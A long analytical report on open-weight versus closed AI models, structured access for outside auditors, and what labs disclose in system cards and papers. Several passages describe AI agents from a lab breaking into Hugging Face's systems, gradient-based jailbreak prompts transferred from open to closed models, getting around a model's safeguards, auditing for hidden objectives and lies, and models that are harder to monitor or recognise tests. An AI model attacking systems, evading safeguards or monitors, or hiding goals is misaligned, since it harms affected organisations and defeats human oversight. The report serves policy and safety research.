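Even careful comparisons can mislead if every lab measures only against the latest release. Suppose each new open model makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. No single release looks alarming, but after five releases the chance of success has risen by about 61%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases can add up. A lab could guard against this by keeping the same baseline for several releases.

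Shevlane and Dafoe go further and exclude the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They would have researchers ask what decision they want the whole field to adopt. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, took the opposite view in July 2026, writing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models already handle (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A rule for the whole field has less force when the next publisher is in another country and hasn't agreed to it. Still, the baseline should include models that people have already downloaded but not future releases, because a future release is still somebody's decision, and labs that cite one another's future releases make those releases more likely.

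### How much time does withholding a model buy?

The answer depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was around three months. The four-month gap corresponds to 8 points on an index that combines many tests of ability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also used a simulated attack on a company network,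 with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model from November 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI considers this comparison weaker than the one on short tasks. In October 2026 Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to estimate a hacking lag of 6 to 7 months.

These figures cover past gaps, and the next one could be larger. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match them. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 in tests by AISI and its American counterpart but remained far behind the leading US models.

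On current evidence, a lab that keeps its best model's weights private probably delays unrestricted use of similar abilities by several months. How much this helps depends on what defenders can do in that time. Mozilla's record suggests that a software maker with early access can repair hundreds of flaws in one month. The same delay would help much less against machine-written text, because a few months' work yields a somewhat better detector that most websites still won't run. Patchable software is the best example for people who want openness, but it is also where a short delay helps most. Z.ai accepted some of this reasoning with GLM-5.3. It held the weights back for two weeks while selected security firms evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is about half the delay that Gokaslan considered normal for a single software flaw.

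The lag also weakens one argument for openness. If researchers can already download a model about as good as the best closed models of four months ago, many can do their work without the weights of today's best closed models.

### GLM-5.2 in the hands of defenders and attackers

The best recent argument for open weights comes from an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in July 2026. AI agents had broken into its systems, and the company needed to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending stolen passwords to another company.

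The attacking agents were OpenAI's, so keeping weights private had not prevented the attack. Published weights had helped with the response. Closed labs could reduce the problem by approving defenders in advance, but a company attacked on a weekend can't wait for approval, and it may have good reasons to keep its data on its own systems. Hugging Face added that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

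The same model also appeals to criminals. A consultant at the security firm GuidePoint told Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's limits. Doing so may take little effort, since the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test. Two models with similar abilities can therefore give an attacker very different amounts of help, which comparing only their abilities would miss.

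Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because ransomware gangs can change their methods in a week, while hospitals take longer. Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, though their slowness also limits what selective access can achieve. Mozilla had the staff to use an unreleased model, but a hospital without such staff gains nothing until its software suppliers have found and fixed the flaws and someone has installed the fixes.

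## How can outsiders study a model without spreading it, and how much access do they need?

Structured access lets outsiders use a model while the lab keeps the model file on its own servers. This is possible because a model is both a file that people can copy and share and a tool that they can use, as Shevlane (2022) explained in *Structured Access*. The lab can change the terms or end access if something goes wrong.

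Publishing only part of the information works less well, because it tends to help either everyone or no one. In 2019 Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but people who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot. The staged release of GPT-2 had a similar weakness. The smaller versions were worse at writing propaganda, but also at everything else, and anyone could retrain them.

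Structured access needs two sets of controls. Controls on use limit who may use the model and for what. They include refusals that the lab trains into the model, rules about permitted applications, and vetting of users. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from retraining the model to remove its refusals or building a copy without them. Without this second set, a skilled person could remove the controls on use.

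### GPT-3 as a research instrument

OpenAI tried structured access on a large scale with GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. In June 2020 it opened an API to approved users but kept the weights private, partly to protect a commercial product and partly because it feared mass-produced disinformation. It allowed uses such as keyword extraction, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. By November 2021 researchers no longer needed approval, although the API was still unavailable in China and Russia.

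For GPT-2, OpenAI negotiated with four research groups. Its academic program for GPT-3 included more than 15 universities by late 2021, gave them free use, and left much of the choice of projects to senior researchers. Many other academics got access outside the program. Without needing a copy of the model, they measured how well GPT-3 did school mathematics and how truthfully it answered questions, showed that it repeated anti-Muslim stereotypes, and investigated why examples in a prompt improve its answers.

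The wider group also found things that OpenAI had missed. Its staff had tried to get GPT-3 to write computer code, and users then got much better code from it just by writing better prompts.

Still, the API was a commercial product, and researchers ran into its limits. One student had to fit her experiments within a monthly quota. A university group used so much free computing that for a couple of weeks it ranked as OpenAI's third biggest customer. Researchers couldn't search the training data, so when GPT-3 solved an apparently new problem, they couldn't rule out that it had read the answer online. They could use only finished models, so they couldn't watch an ability appear during training.

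GPT-3's users also couldn't see the model's internal activity, only its output. Connor Leahy, who had earlier tried to copy GPT-2, was by then helping the research group EleutherAI train open models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and his team trained a small program to recognize qualities such as rudeness or humor from the activity in a single layer. The program did better with deeper layers, until the last, where its performance collapsed. If that pattern is general, a model's output leaves out much of the information about the input that its inner layers contain.

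OpenAI could see which applications developers were building with GPT-3, but it published no breakdown of them. Outsiders therefore studied the dangers of generated text, because GPT-3 writes text, although some applications used it to sort search results.

As with GPT-2, limited access to GPT-3 led some researchers to build their own model. BigScience, a project that Hugging Face organized, set out to make an open model partly because researchers couldn't get GPT-3's training data or intermediate versions.

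### What each kind of access shows, and what it can leak

A lab can give outsiders much more access than GPT-3's early users had. The table lists the main options, based on *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and colleagues) and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024).

| Access to | What researchers can study | What could leak or go wrong |
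|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Refusals, errors, bias, and abilities that a good prompt brings out | Enough text to train an imitation |
| Word probabilities | How close the model is to giving a rare answer | Clues to the model's size and design |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities that safety training has hidden, and how easily they return | The examples and methods that brought them back |
| Versions without refusals | The most the model can do | Direct help with an attack, if a tester is dishonest |
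| Internal activity and weights | Why the model behaves as it does, and failures that ordinary prompts don't trigger | Enough detail to rebuild parts of the model or, with the weights, the model itself |
| Training data | What the model could have learned, and whether it has seen a test before | Trade secrets, and methods that rivals could copy |

Word probabilities let researchers measure rare behavior with far fewer queries. Suppose a model would begin its answer to a forbidden question with "yes" once in 10,000 attempts. A researcher who sees only text needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing that even once. A researcher who sees the probabilities needs only one query, provided the API reports the probability of "yes". But the probabilities also help people work out a closed model's internal dimensions.

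Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training has hidden, so a researcher who fine-tunes a model learns what someone who stole the model, or a customer the lab allows to fine-tune it, could get from it.

Training data can show problems that nobody thought to test for. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found child abuse material that earlier users had overlooked. A lab could let outsiders search its data without downloading it. Such a search would also have shown whether GPT-3 was repeating something from the web.

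Researchers should also have access to older models. Anderljung and colleagues point out that researchers benefit from studying these after newer ones appear, but labs often withdraw them. They also want researchers to have access to the "base model", the version before the lab trains it to behave like an assistant, and note that a lab can provide this through an API.

The table runs roughly from the least view of a model's interior to the most, but the danger doesn't rise in the same order. Charnock and colleagues class a version without refusals as black-box access because it shows a tester nothing of the interior, yet it is what somebody planning a cyberattack would most like to have. A record of internal activity would be of little use to that person, though a rival lab might learn from it. A lab has to check who the testers are and watch what they do to prevent misuse, and limit what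 information leaves its servers to prevent copying.

### Are outputs enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough, mainly because a finite number of them can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. An auditor who tries a million prompts without getting a dangerous answer may still have missed a prompt that produces one, because the possible prompts are practically endless and the auditor chose which to try.

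They give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With only the outputs, the auditor can do no more than collect conversations and look for signs of flattery. An auditor who can see the model's internal activity can also train a program to guess the user's politics from it. If the program fails, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics and so can't be adjusting its answers to them. This is much stronger evidence than a set of conversations with no sign of flattery, though it depends on the program being good enough to find the information if it is there.

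White-box access also makes attacks more efficient. With the weights, a researcher can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would change the output, and use software to follow those calculations toward a prompt that breaks the safeguards. These prompts often look like gibberish that a person would never think of. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this method. The people who found them had no access to those models' weights, so they developed the attacks on an open-weight model and then tried them on the closed ones. Outsiders can therefore get part of the benefit of white-box access without the lab's help, as long as open models resemble closed ones closely enough.

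Much of the evidence in Casper and colleagues' 2024 paper comes from image recognition and small networks, and they acknowledge that methods for interpreting large models are imperfect. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, see advantages in black-box access. It shows how the actual system behaves, works with any system design, and lets an auditor easily repeat queries. They call black-box access the minimum for a useful audit and leave open when an auditor needs more, so the two papers are compatible.

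In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested the question more directly with an auditing game in which teams had to discover a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, but the team with only API access did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result alone doesn't show which mattered. Separate research on detecting deception found that methods using a model's internals only slightly outperformed methods using only its text.

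### When data and computing power can replace access

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far an auditor can make up for poor access. In three experiments, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out an audit. They varied the probe's size, how much of the audited model it could see, and how many queries it learned from.

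In the fairness experiment, the probe had to estimate the fairness gap of a classifier (a program that sorts cases into two classes), which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of gaps. Enlarging the probe cut its average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and giving the larger probes more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. Giving the probe access to the classifiers' internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on outputs, so an auditor with enough of them can estimate it directly.

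Access mattered far more for catching a dishonest developer. Here the researchers trained 1,500 classifiers and simulated a developer who answered some queries with the classifier's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. They scored the probe on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfectly separating honest from false answers. A probe given only the yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5, however many queries it had. On average, access to the raw number behind each prediction raised the score by 0.08, access to the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input raised it by 0.05.

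The last experiment used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe had to tell lies from honest replies, and the researchers scored it on the same scale:

- With 3,000 conversations and no view of the internal layers, it scored 0.90.
- With 100 conversations and the layer nearest the output, it scored 0.92.
- With 3,000 conversations and that layer, it scored 0.98.

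On average, thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. But results varied by model, so an access rule that works for one may be too strict or too lax for another. A probe that saw only text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model. On Mistral's model, extra data could fully replace the missing layers.

The high scores probably exaggerate how well anyone can detect lies in practice. The probes learned from models that had been told to deceive. When Goyal and colleagues tested the best-equipped probes on kinds of lie that weren't in the training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind it was no better than guessing. More training data often made this worse, apparently because the probes learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. The classifiers in the other two experiments were also tiny,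 with five numbers as input. Goyal and colleagues don't claim that their results represent all audits.

Even so, the experiments suggest that how much access an audit needs depends on whether the model's outputs contain the answer. An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring model favors men needs many queries and would gain little from the weights, but one who suspects a lab of doctoring the outputs needs to see inside the model. Ten months earlier, Charnock and colleagues had written that different aspects of access don't seem to replace one another, and gave the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. That is right for backdoors, because an auditor is unlikely to find the trigger by chance, but it is too strong as a general rule.

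The result on lies also suggests a compromise. If one layer supplies nearly all the benefit, a lab could show auditors the activity in that layer through an API and keep everything else private. The lab would first have to check what that activity reveals about the model's design.

### Three levels of access, and how to secure them

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for tests of dangerous capabilities, each covering the model, information about it, and time.

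| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, versions without refusals, versions from during training, the model's written reasoning, and a switch for the safety filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities, control over sampling, and the filters' responses | Full internal activity, fine-tuning toward any goal the evaluator sets, and direct access to the filters |
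| Information | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, a list of safeguards, and statements about the lab's own tests | The methods behind the lab's own tests, and the model's settings and tool connections | A detailed breakdown of the training data, and full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Exceptional gains, or a release that depends on the result |

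Level 1 goes well beyond what a paying customer gets. The 20 days come from a European code of practice, and labs have often allowed much less. Two outside groups had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Time is easy to overlook because it involves no secrets. But an evaluator with a week can do little more than run existing tests, and can't find out whether a poor result reflects the model or a mistake in the test. More access can even be wasted on such a schedule, because evaluators don't have time to read the documents.

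Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box methods on any closed model. They thought every leading lab could provide Level 2 access, because labs had already provided most of its elements separately and could control the remaining risks.

The simplest precaution is to run the evaluator's work on the lab's servers. Shevlane suggested that a researcher could send the lab a program that analyzes the model's interior, and the lab could run it and return the results. Casper and colleagues describe a more flexible version in which researchers develop their tests on a mock model that they can fully inspect, then submit the tests to run on the real one. They also propose secure rooms at the lab for work that needs the weights, and point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites.

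Charnock and colleagues add measures that other industries use routinely. A lab can issue accounts that expire automatically, limit each evaluator's access to what the task requires, log every action, and require confidentiality by contract. Cryptographic methods could one day let an evaluator verify facts about a model without seeing it, but they are still too slow for large models.

Casper and colleagues explain that a small subset of a model's weights would probably be harmless in an auditor's hands, but that certain combinations of weights and internal activity could let someone reconstruct weights they were never given. The lab therefore can't rely on a ban on sharing weights and has to judge each request by what a clever recipient could calculate from the information it provides.

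Evaluators who work for several labs could also accidentally carry know-how from one to another. But labs often hire one another's researchers, and Casper and colleagues think employees may be the greater risk. A lab that trusts hundreds of staff with its secrets has a weak case for refusing a few outsiders under similar contracts, if it can enforce them equally well.

### When the public version is not the strongest one

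In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to reserve some of their models' most dangerous abilities, especially in hacking, for users they had vetted. This has made it harder for other researchers to know what they are testing.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to their system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks (Anthropic, 2026). Fable is for general use and does not perform certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser restrictions, and Anthropic gives only vetted people and organizations direct access to it.

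OpenAI runs a program called Daybreak for people who defend computer systems. Its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for authorized defensive work, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol to find unknown flaws and develop attacks that exploit them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its first model with what it calls critical cybersecurity capability, and that Daybreak customers got it before the public.

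In the spring, Anthropic limited its first Mythos model to 11 organizations, while OpenAI opened GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of verified defenders, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes how OpenAI checks the identity of individuals, has a separate route for companies, and invites some researchers and teams to use more permissive models. In June, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and to some biologists. It planned a broader program but had no clear timeline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

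These categories suit people who want to use a model to protect something or to do science. They are less suited to people who want to find out how dangerous the model is, such as a political scientist who studies propaganda or a statistician checking the lab's published results.

A researcher without approval can test the public version, but may end up studying something other than the model itself. According to TechSpot, when a request to Fable 5 triggered the safeguards, the system silently passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If a researcher asks Fable 5 for a hundred working attacks and gets none, the result might reflect the filter that intercepted the requests, Opus 4.8's refusals or Opus 4.8's limited skill, rather than Fable 5's abilities.

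Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. That is reassuring for customers but not for people who study dangerous uses, because the filters are designed to catch the kinds of requests they make. If ten sessions in a thousand were security tests and the filters caught all ten, every test would be spoiled, but the average would rise by only one percentage point.

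Tests of the public version are still the right evidence of what an ordinary subscriber can get, but they are poor evidence of what a vetted user, a thief with the weights, or someone who has learned to get past the filter could do. Labs could easily remove much of the confusion by labeling each answer with the model that produced it. Letting more researchers switch the filters off, as in Level 1, would also help, but it requires trusting them.

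### Who chooses the critics?

Under all these arrangements, the lab decides who may examine its model closely. It could turn away researchers who have embarrassed it before, and outsiders might never learn of the refusal. Even a lab with good intentions can choose badly. *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that selecting researchers by priority fields may miss contributions that nobody foresaw. For example, the users who showed how well GPT-3 could write code were not people OpenAI had picked for that purpose. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) cautions that special access for academics could widen the gap between well-connected institutions and the rest.

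Shevlane anticipated a broader form of this complaint, that structured access concentrates power in the labs, and gave two replies. One is that open release doesn't really share out power. It lets people use a model as they like but gives them no say in how others use it, and those who already have money and authority may benefit most. He compares AI to handcuffs, which don't spread the power of arrest however many people own them. This is a fair point about using models, but it doesn't answer the complaint about studying them, because critics need permission to investigate a model through an API but not one with open weights.

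His other reply is stronger. Someone other than the company that stores a model could decide who may study it. A government could require labs to give outside researchers some minimum of access, or an independent body could host models from many labs and set common rules for who gets what access. The lab would still need a way to object, because it knows best what a particular request might reveal. Casper and colleagues suggest letting the lab challenge a specific request and having someone else rule on the challenge.

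The objection has little force against ordinary API access. By late 2021, anyone in a supported country could study GPT-3 without OpenAI approving their research question. The objection is more serious for unrestricted fine-tuning, versions of a model that don't refuse requests, and access to a model's internals, because some selection of researchers is unavoidable there. If the lab alone chooses these researchers, it can't expect the public to give much weight to their approval, however good they are.

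Taking the choice away from labs would not be enough to get researchers working, though. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programs that give academics AI models or computing power, six of them run by leading labs. Most support research that uses AI, so they are only a rough guide to access for studying its risks. Nine stated who could apply, but six didn't specify how long access would last, and seven reported nothing about whether recipients used their access. Eight or nine, depending on how strictly one reads the terms, left unclear whether a researcher could start work without further action by the university.

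Lavinda's case shows how a project can stall at that point. She had won a 25-seat workspace for her research team, but her university required staff to consult the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. She asked, received an automatic ticket, and still had no substantive answer 18 days later. That is most of the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues would allow for an entire evaluation, though 18 days is not long for a university, and this is one case, told by the person it frustrated. Lavinda recommends that programs report how many awards are ever used and how much time passes before first use.

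## What do labs find out about their own models, and what do they leave unstudied?

A lab's own staff don't have to apply for access. They can test a model while it is still in training, try versions that no outsider will use, and retrain it if they dislike the results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safety work that starts long before release. OpenAI keeps models in closed test environments during research, then checks and monitors them while its employees use them.

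Labs can also use internal material to build tests that nobody else could. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol for serious misaligned behavior, meaning actions against what the developer or user wanted.

On one question labs are almost the only possible source, namely how much AI is speeding up AI research itself. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call this the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump in abilities. They think outsiders who tried to infer it from indirect signals would get far less reliable answers. They also expect labs to hesitate before sharing it, because rivals and regulators would be interested. (Language models did most of the drafting of this RAND report,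 and researchers directed and checked it.)

The lab can also change its training in response to what it finds, whereas an outside researcher can only recommend such changes. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted one on 28 August under stricter requirements.

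But the same episode is evidence against relying on labs for early warning. OpenAI had the records, but according to its technical report on the incident, it traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first and disclosed it four days before OpenAI traced it.

### What a system card covers, and what a reader can check

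Labs publish most of their in-house testing in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI describes its card for GPT-5.6 as a detailed account of its work to understand and reduce the model's risks before deployment. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 ran to 244 pages, according to a review by the blogger Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.8*. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that much of a card contains no surprises but has to be there in case something goes wrong. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the documents into trading cards so people can compare what labs disclose and spot the gaps.

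Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, is a fair example of what labs study about their own models. It covers help with chemical and biological weapons, hacking, automated AI research, and the risk that the model acts against its makers' intentions. It also reports how the model handles harmful requests, users' wellbeing and political questions, and how safely it controls a computer.

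| Anthropic's claim about Opus 5.5 | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|
| It gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5 | Both models and a comparable set of requests |
| It got worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations | The same, with more time |
| Without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested | A version without those safeguards |
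| With reduced safety training, it was better than Opus 5 at running a simulated covert influence campaign | That special version, and the simulation |
| Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical way around its cyber safeguards | One counterexample to refute it, though no number of failed attempts would confirm it |
| It falls short of the threshold for help with novel weapons | Restricted tests, specialists, and agreement on where the threshold lies |
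| Internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI | Anthropic's internal records |

Claims about ordinary refusals are the easiest to check. The claims that matter most to the release decision are near the bottom of the table, and readers have little evidence for them beyond Anthropic's word and, for automated research, its statement that outside testers reached a consistent result. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues more generally that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or lets anyone tell whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

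A patient reader can still catch some things, such as a change in the threshold. In his review of the Opus 4.8 card, Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic had rewritten its definition of dangerous help with novel biological and chemical weapons. A model used to meet the threshold if it could significantly help people planning an attack. Now it must be able to substitute for scarce, world-class experts, which is harder. Anthropic described the change as a revision in its policy document but as a clarification in the card.

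Anthropic was still using the stricter test in September. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace rare expert talent and so fell short of the threshold. A model can fall short of that threshold and still meet the earlier, easier definition. Anthropic's reason for the new definition is that rare expertise is what limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic may well be right, but a company that wants to sell the model is a bad choice to decide whether the threshold should change.

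Labs are also running out of useful formal tests. According to Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic's usual methods couldn't rule out that the model had reached a high threshold for autonomous research, so the company relied on a survey of its employees. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz complains that later models score so high on tests of autonomy that the tests no longer separate them, and that impressions take their place. Employees who use a model all day are worth asking, but they have a financial interest in the answer.

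Labs differ in how much they report. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, finds OpenAI's card thin compared with Anthropic's and doubts that its tests would detect a new kind of problem. He suggests that every lab run all the tests that any lab runs. This would make models comparable and stop a lab from quietly leaving out a test it expects its model to fail, but it wouldn't help with a danger that no lab has a test for.

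### What the labs' research papers are about

System cards cover one model at a time. To look at research over several years, Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They roughly halved the set with a keyword search for terms such as "safety" and "bias", then used a language model to narrow it to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and to sort each into one of eight categories. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they credited each institution according to its share of the authors.

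The companies' safety work focused on alignment, which means training models to behave as people intend, and on testing and evaluation. Both happen mostly before release. Universities did far more of the influential work on bias. Overall, safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for safety papers than any of the six universities.

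Strauss and colleagues then searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers, including those outside the safety set, for words about high-stakes uses and risks after release. They found 67 company papers (4% of all company papers) and 217 university papers (6% of all university papers). The rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers |
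|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the rate universities did, probably because wrong answers drive customers away. They wrote about medicine and misinformation at a much lower rate than universities. On several other topics, the two groups' rates were nearly the same. Neither group had any papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families had already sued one chatbot company over harm to teenagers.

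The 4% and 6% are rough figures because they measure how often certain words appear in abstracts, which is only loosely connected with how much anyone studied harm. The search for medical papers looked for "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it would miss an abstract that mentioned only patients. The finance search counted any paper with the word "financial" in its abstract, and fewer than a fifth of the papers it found were about safety.

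The finding about alignment and testing has a different weakness, because it depends on how a language model sorted the papers. The model had only titles and abstracts to work from and could give each paper only one label. Several papers on flattery and persuasion, some widely cited, ended up under alignment and other headings, so the category for risks after release looked emptier than it was. Strauss and colleagues noticed this and used the keyword search to recover them. They report no comparison with human judgment, and different parts of their paper name different OpenAI models as the one used for sorting. A separate check, also by language models, suggested that between 15% and 35% of the testing papers dealt seriously with models in use.

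The six universities are famous for computer science, and a sample with more public health or communications researchers might have found more papers on hospitals and misinformation. The sample also has no Chinese labs. It probably understates the companies' influence, because the researchers didn't collect papers from Meta's website and their data lack an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. They also left out system cards, where labs report many of their tests of dangerous abilities, so the study is good evidence of what labs publish as research but much weaker evidence of what they know.

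Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with catastrophic risks from future AI. Commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation, though, because universities with no chatbot to sell neglected the same topics nearly as much. University researchers have the excuse that they can't see the logs, but companies can see them. Google DeepMind's researchers had rated persuasion the highest of several dangers they tested, yet it attracted very few papers. Strauss and colleagues also found little or no published research on whether businesses that build products on a lab's API install their own safeguards.

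### Who decides what gets published

Nobody can count the studies that labs have suppressed. The best-known dispute was at Google, which in late 2020 told Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. The paper discussed the models' environmental costs and the biases they absorb from their training data. Google said the paper ignored relevant research and fell short of the company's standards. Gebru left that December. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

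The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, came out in March 2021. Google couldn't have suppressed it entirely, because one of its lead authors, Emily Bender, worked at the University of Washington. If all the authors had been Google employees and none had complained in public, outsiders might never have heard of it. They may not have heard of similar cases, so it's hard to say whether this one was unusual.

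Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research and concludes that labs have more control over publication than any other institution in the field. One interviewee imagined a lab telling a researcher, "I'm paying you $200,000 a year, this is the least you can do". Labs use this power with some care, because they want to keep their researchers happy. Strauss and colleagues mention suspicions that Google DeepMind has deliberately been publishing less for competitive reasons, and its output did fall steeply between 2023 and 2024. But Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published less, so secrecy is at most part of the reason.

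Selective reporting is easier to catch when outsiders can run the same test. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems whose creation OpenAI had funded. Epoch AI, which built the test, got about 10% with the version of o3 released the following April. That version differed from the December one, and Epoch AI noted that OpenAI may also have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. Both scores could be honest, but a customer who expected the first and got the second would have reason to feel misled.

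Some of the scores that labs advertise can't be compared in this way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cites both outside tests and the company's own, including the internal GDPval v2, on which Astra beat every other model OpenAI tried. Sarma and colleagues want ongoing evaluation to take place outside the labs, partly because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years and some test questions leak into training data.

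A lab's incentives also depend on the test. It wants a high score for office work, but a low score on a test of weapons knowledge lets it release the model with fewer restrictions, and the simplest way to get a low score is to put little effort into the test. An inflated score on a public benchmark will probably embarrass the lab eventually, but an outsider without the restricted version can't easily discover that the lab put little effort into a weapons test.

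### Findings that cost the lab something

Labs still publish many unfavorable findings about their own models. Anthropic published Opus 5.5's poorer results on surveillance and influence operations in its own card for the model. Researchers at Anthropic also helped show that training on people's ratings, the method that made the company's products popular, teaches models to flatter users. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It also acknowledged that models can sometimes recognize a test, which limits what good behavior in a test proves.

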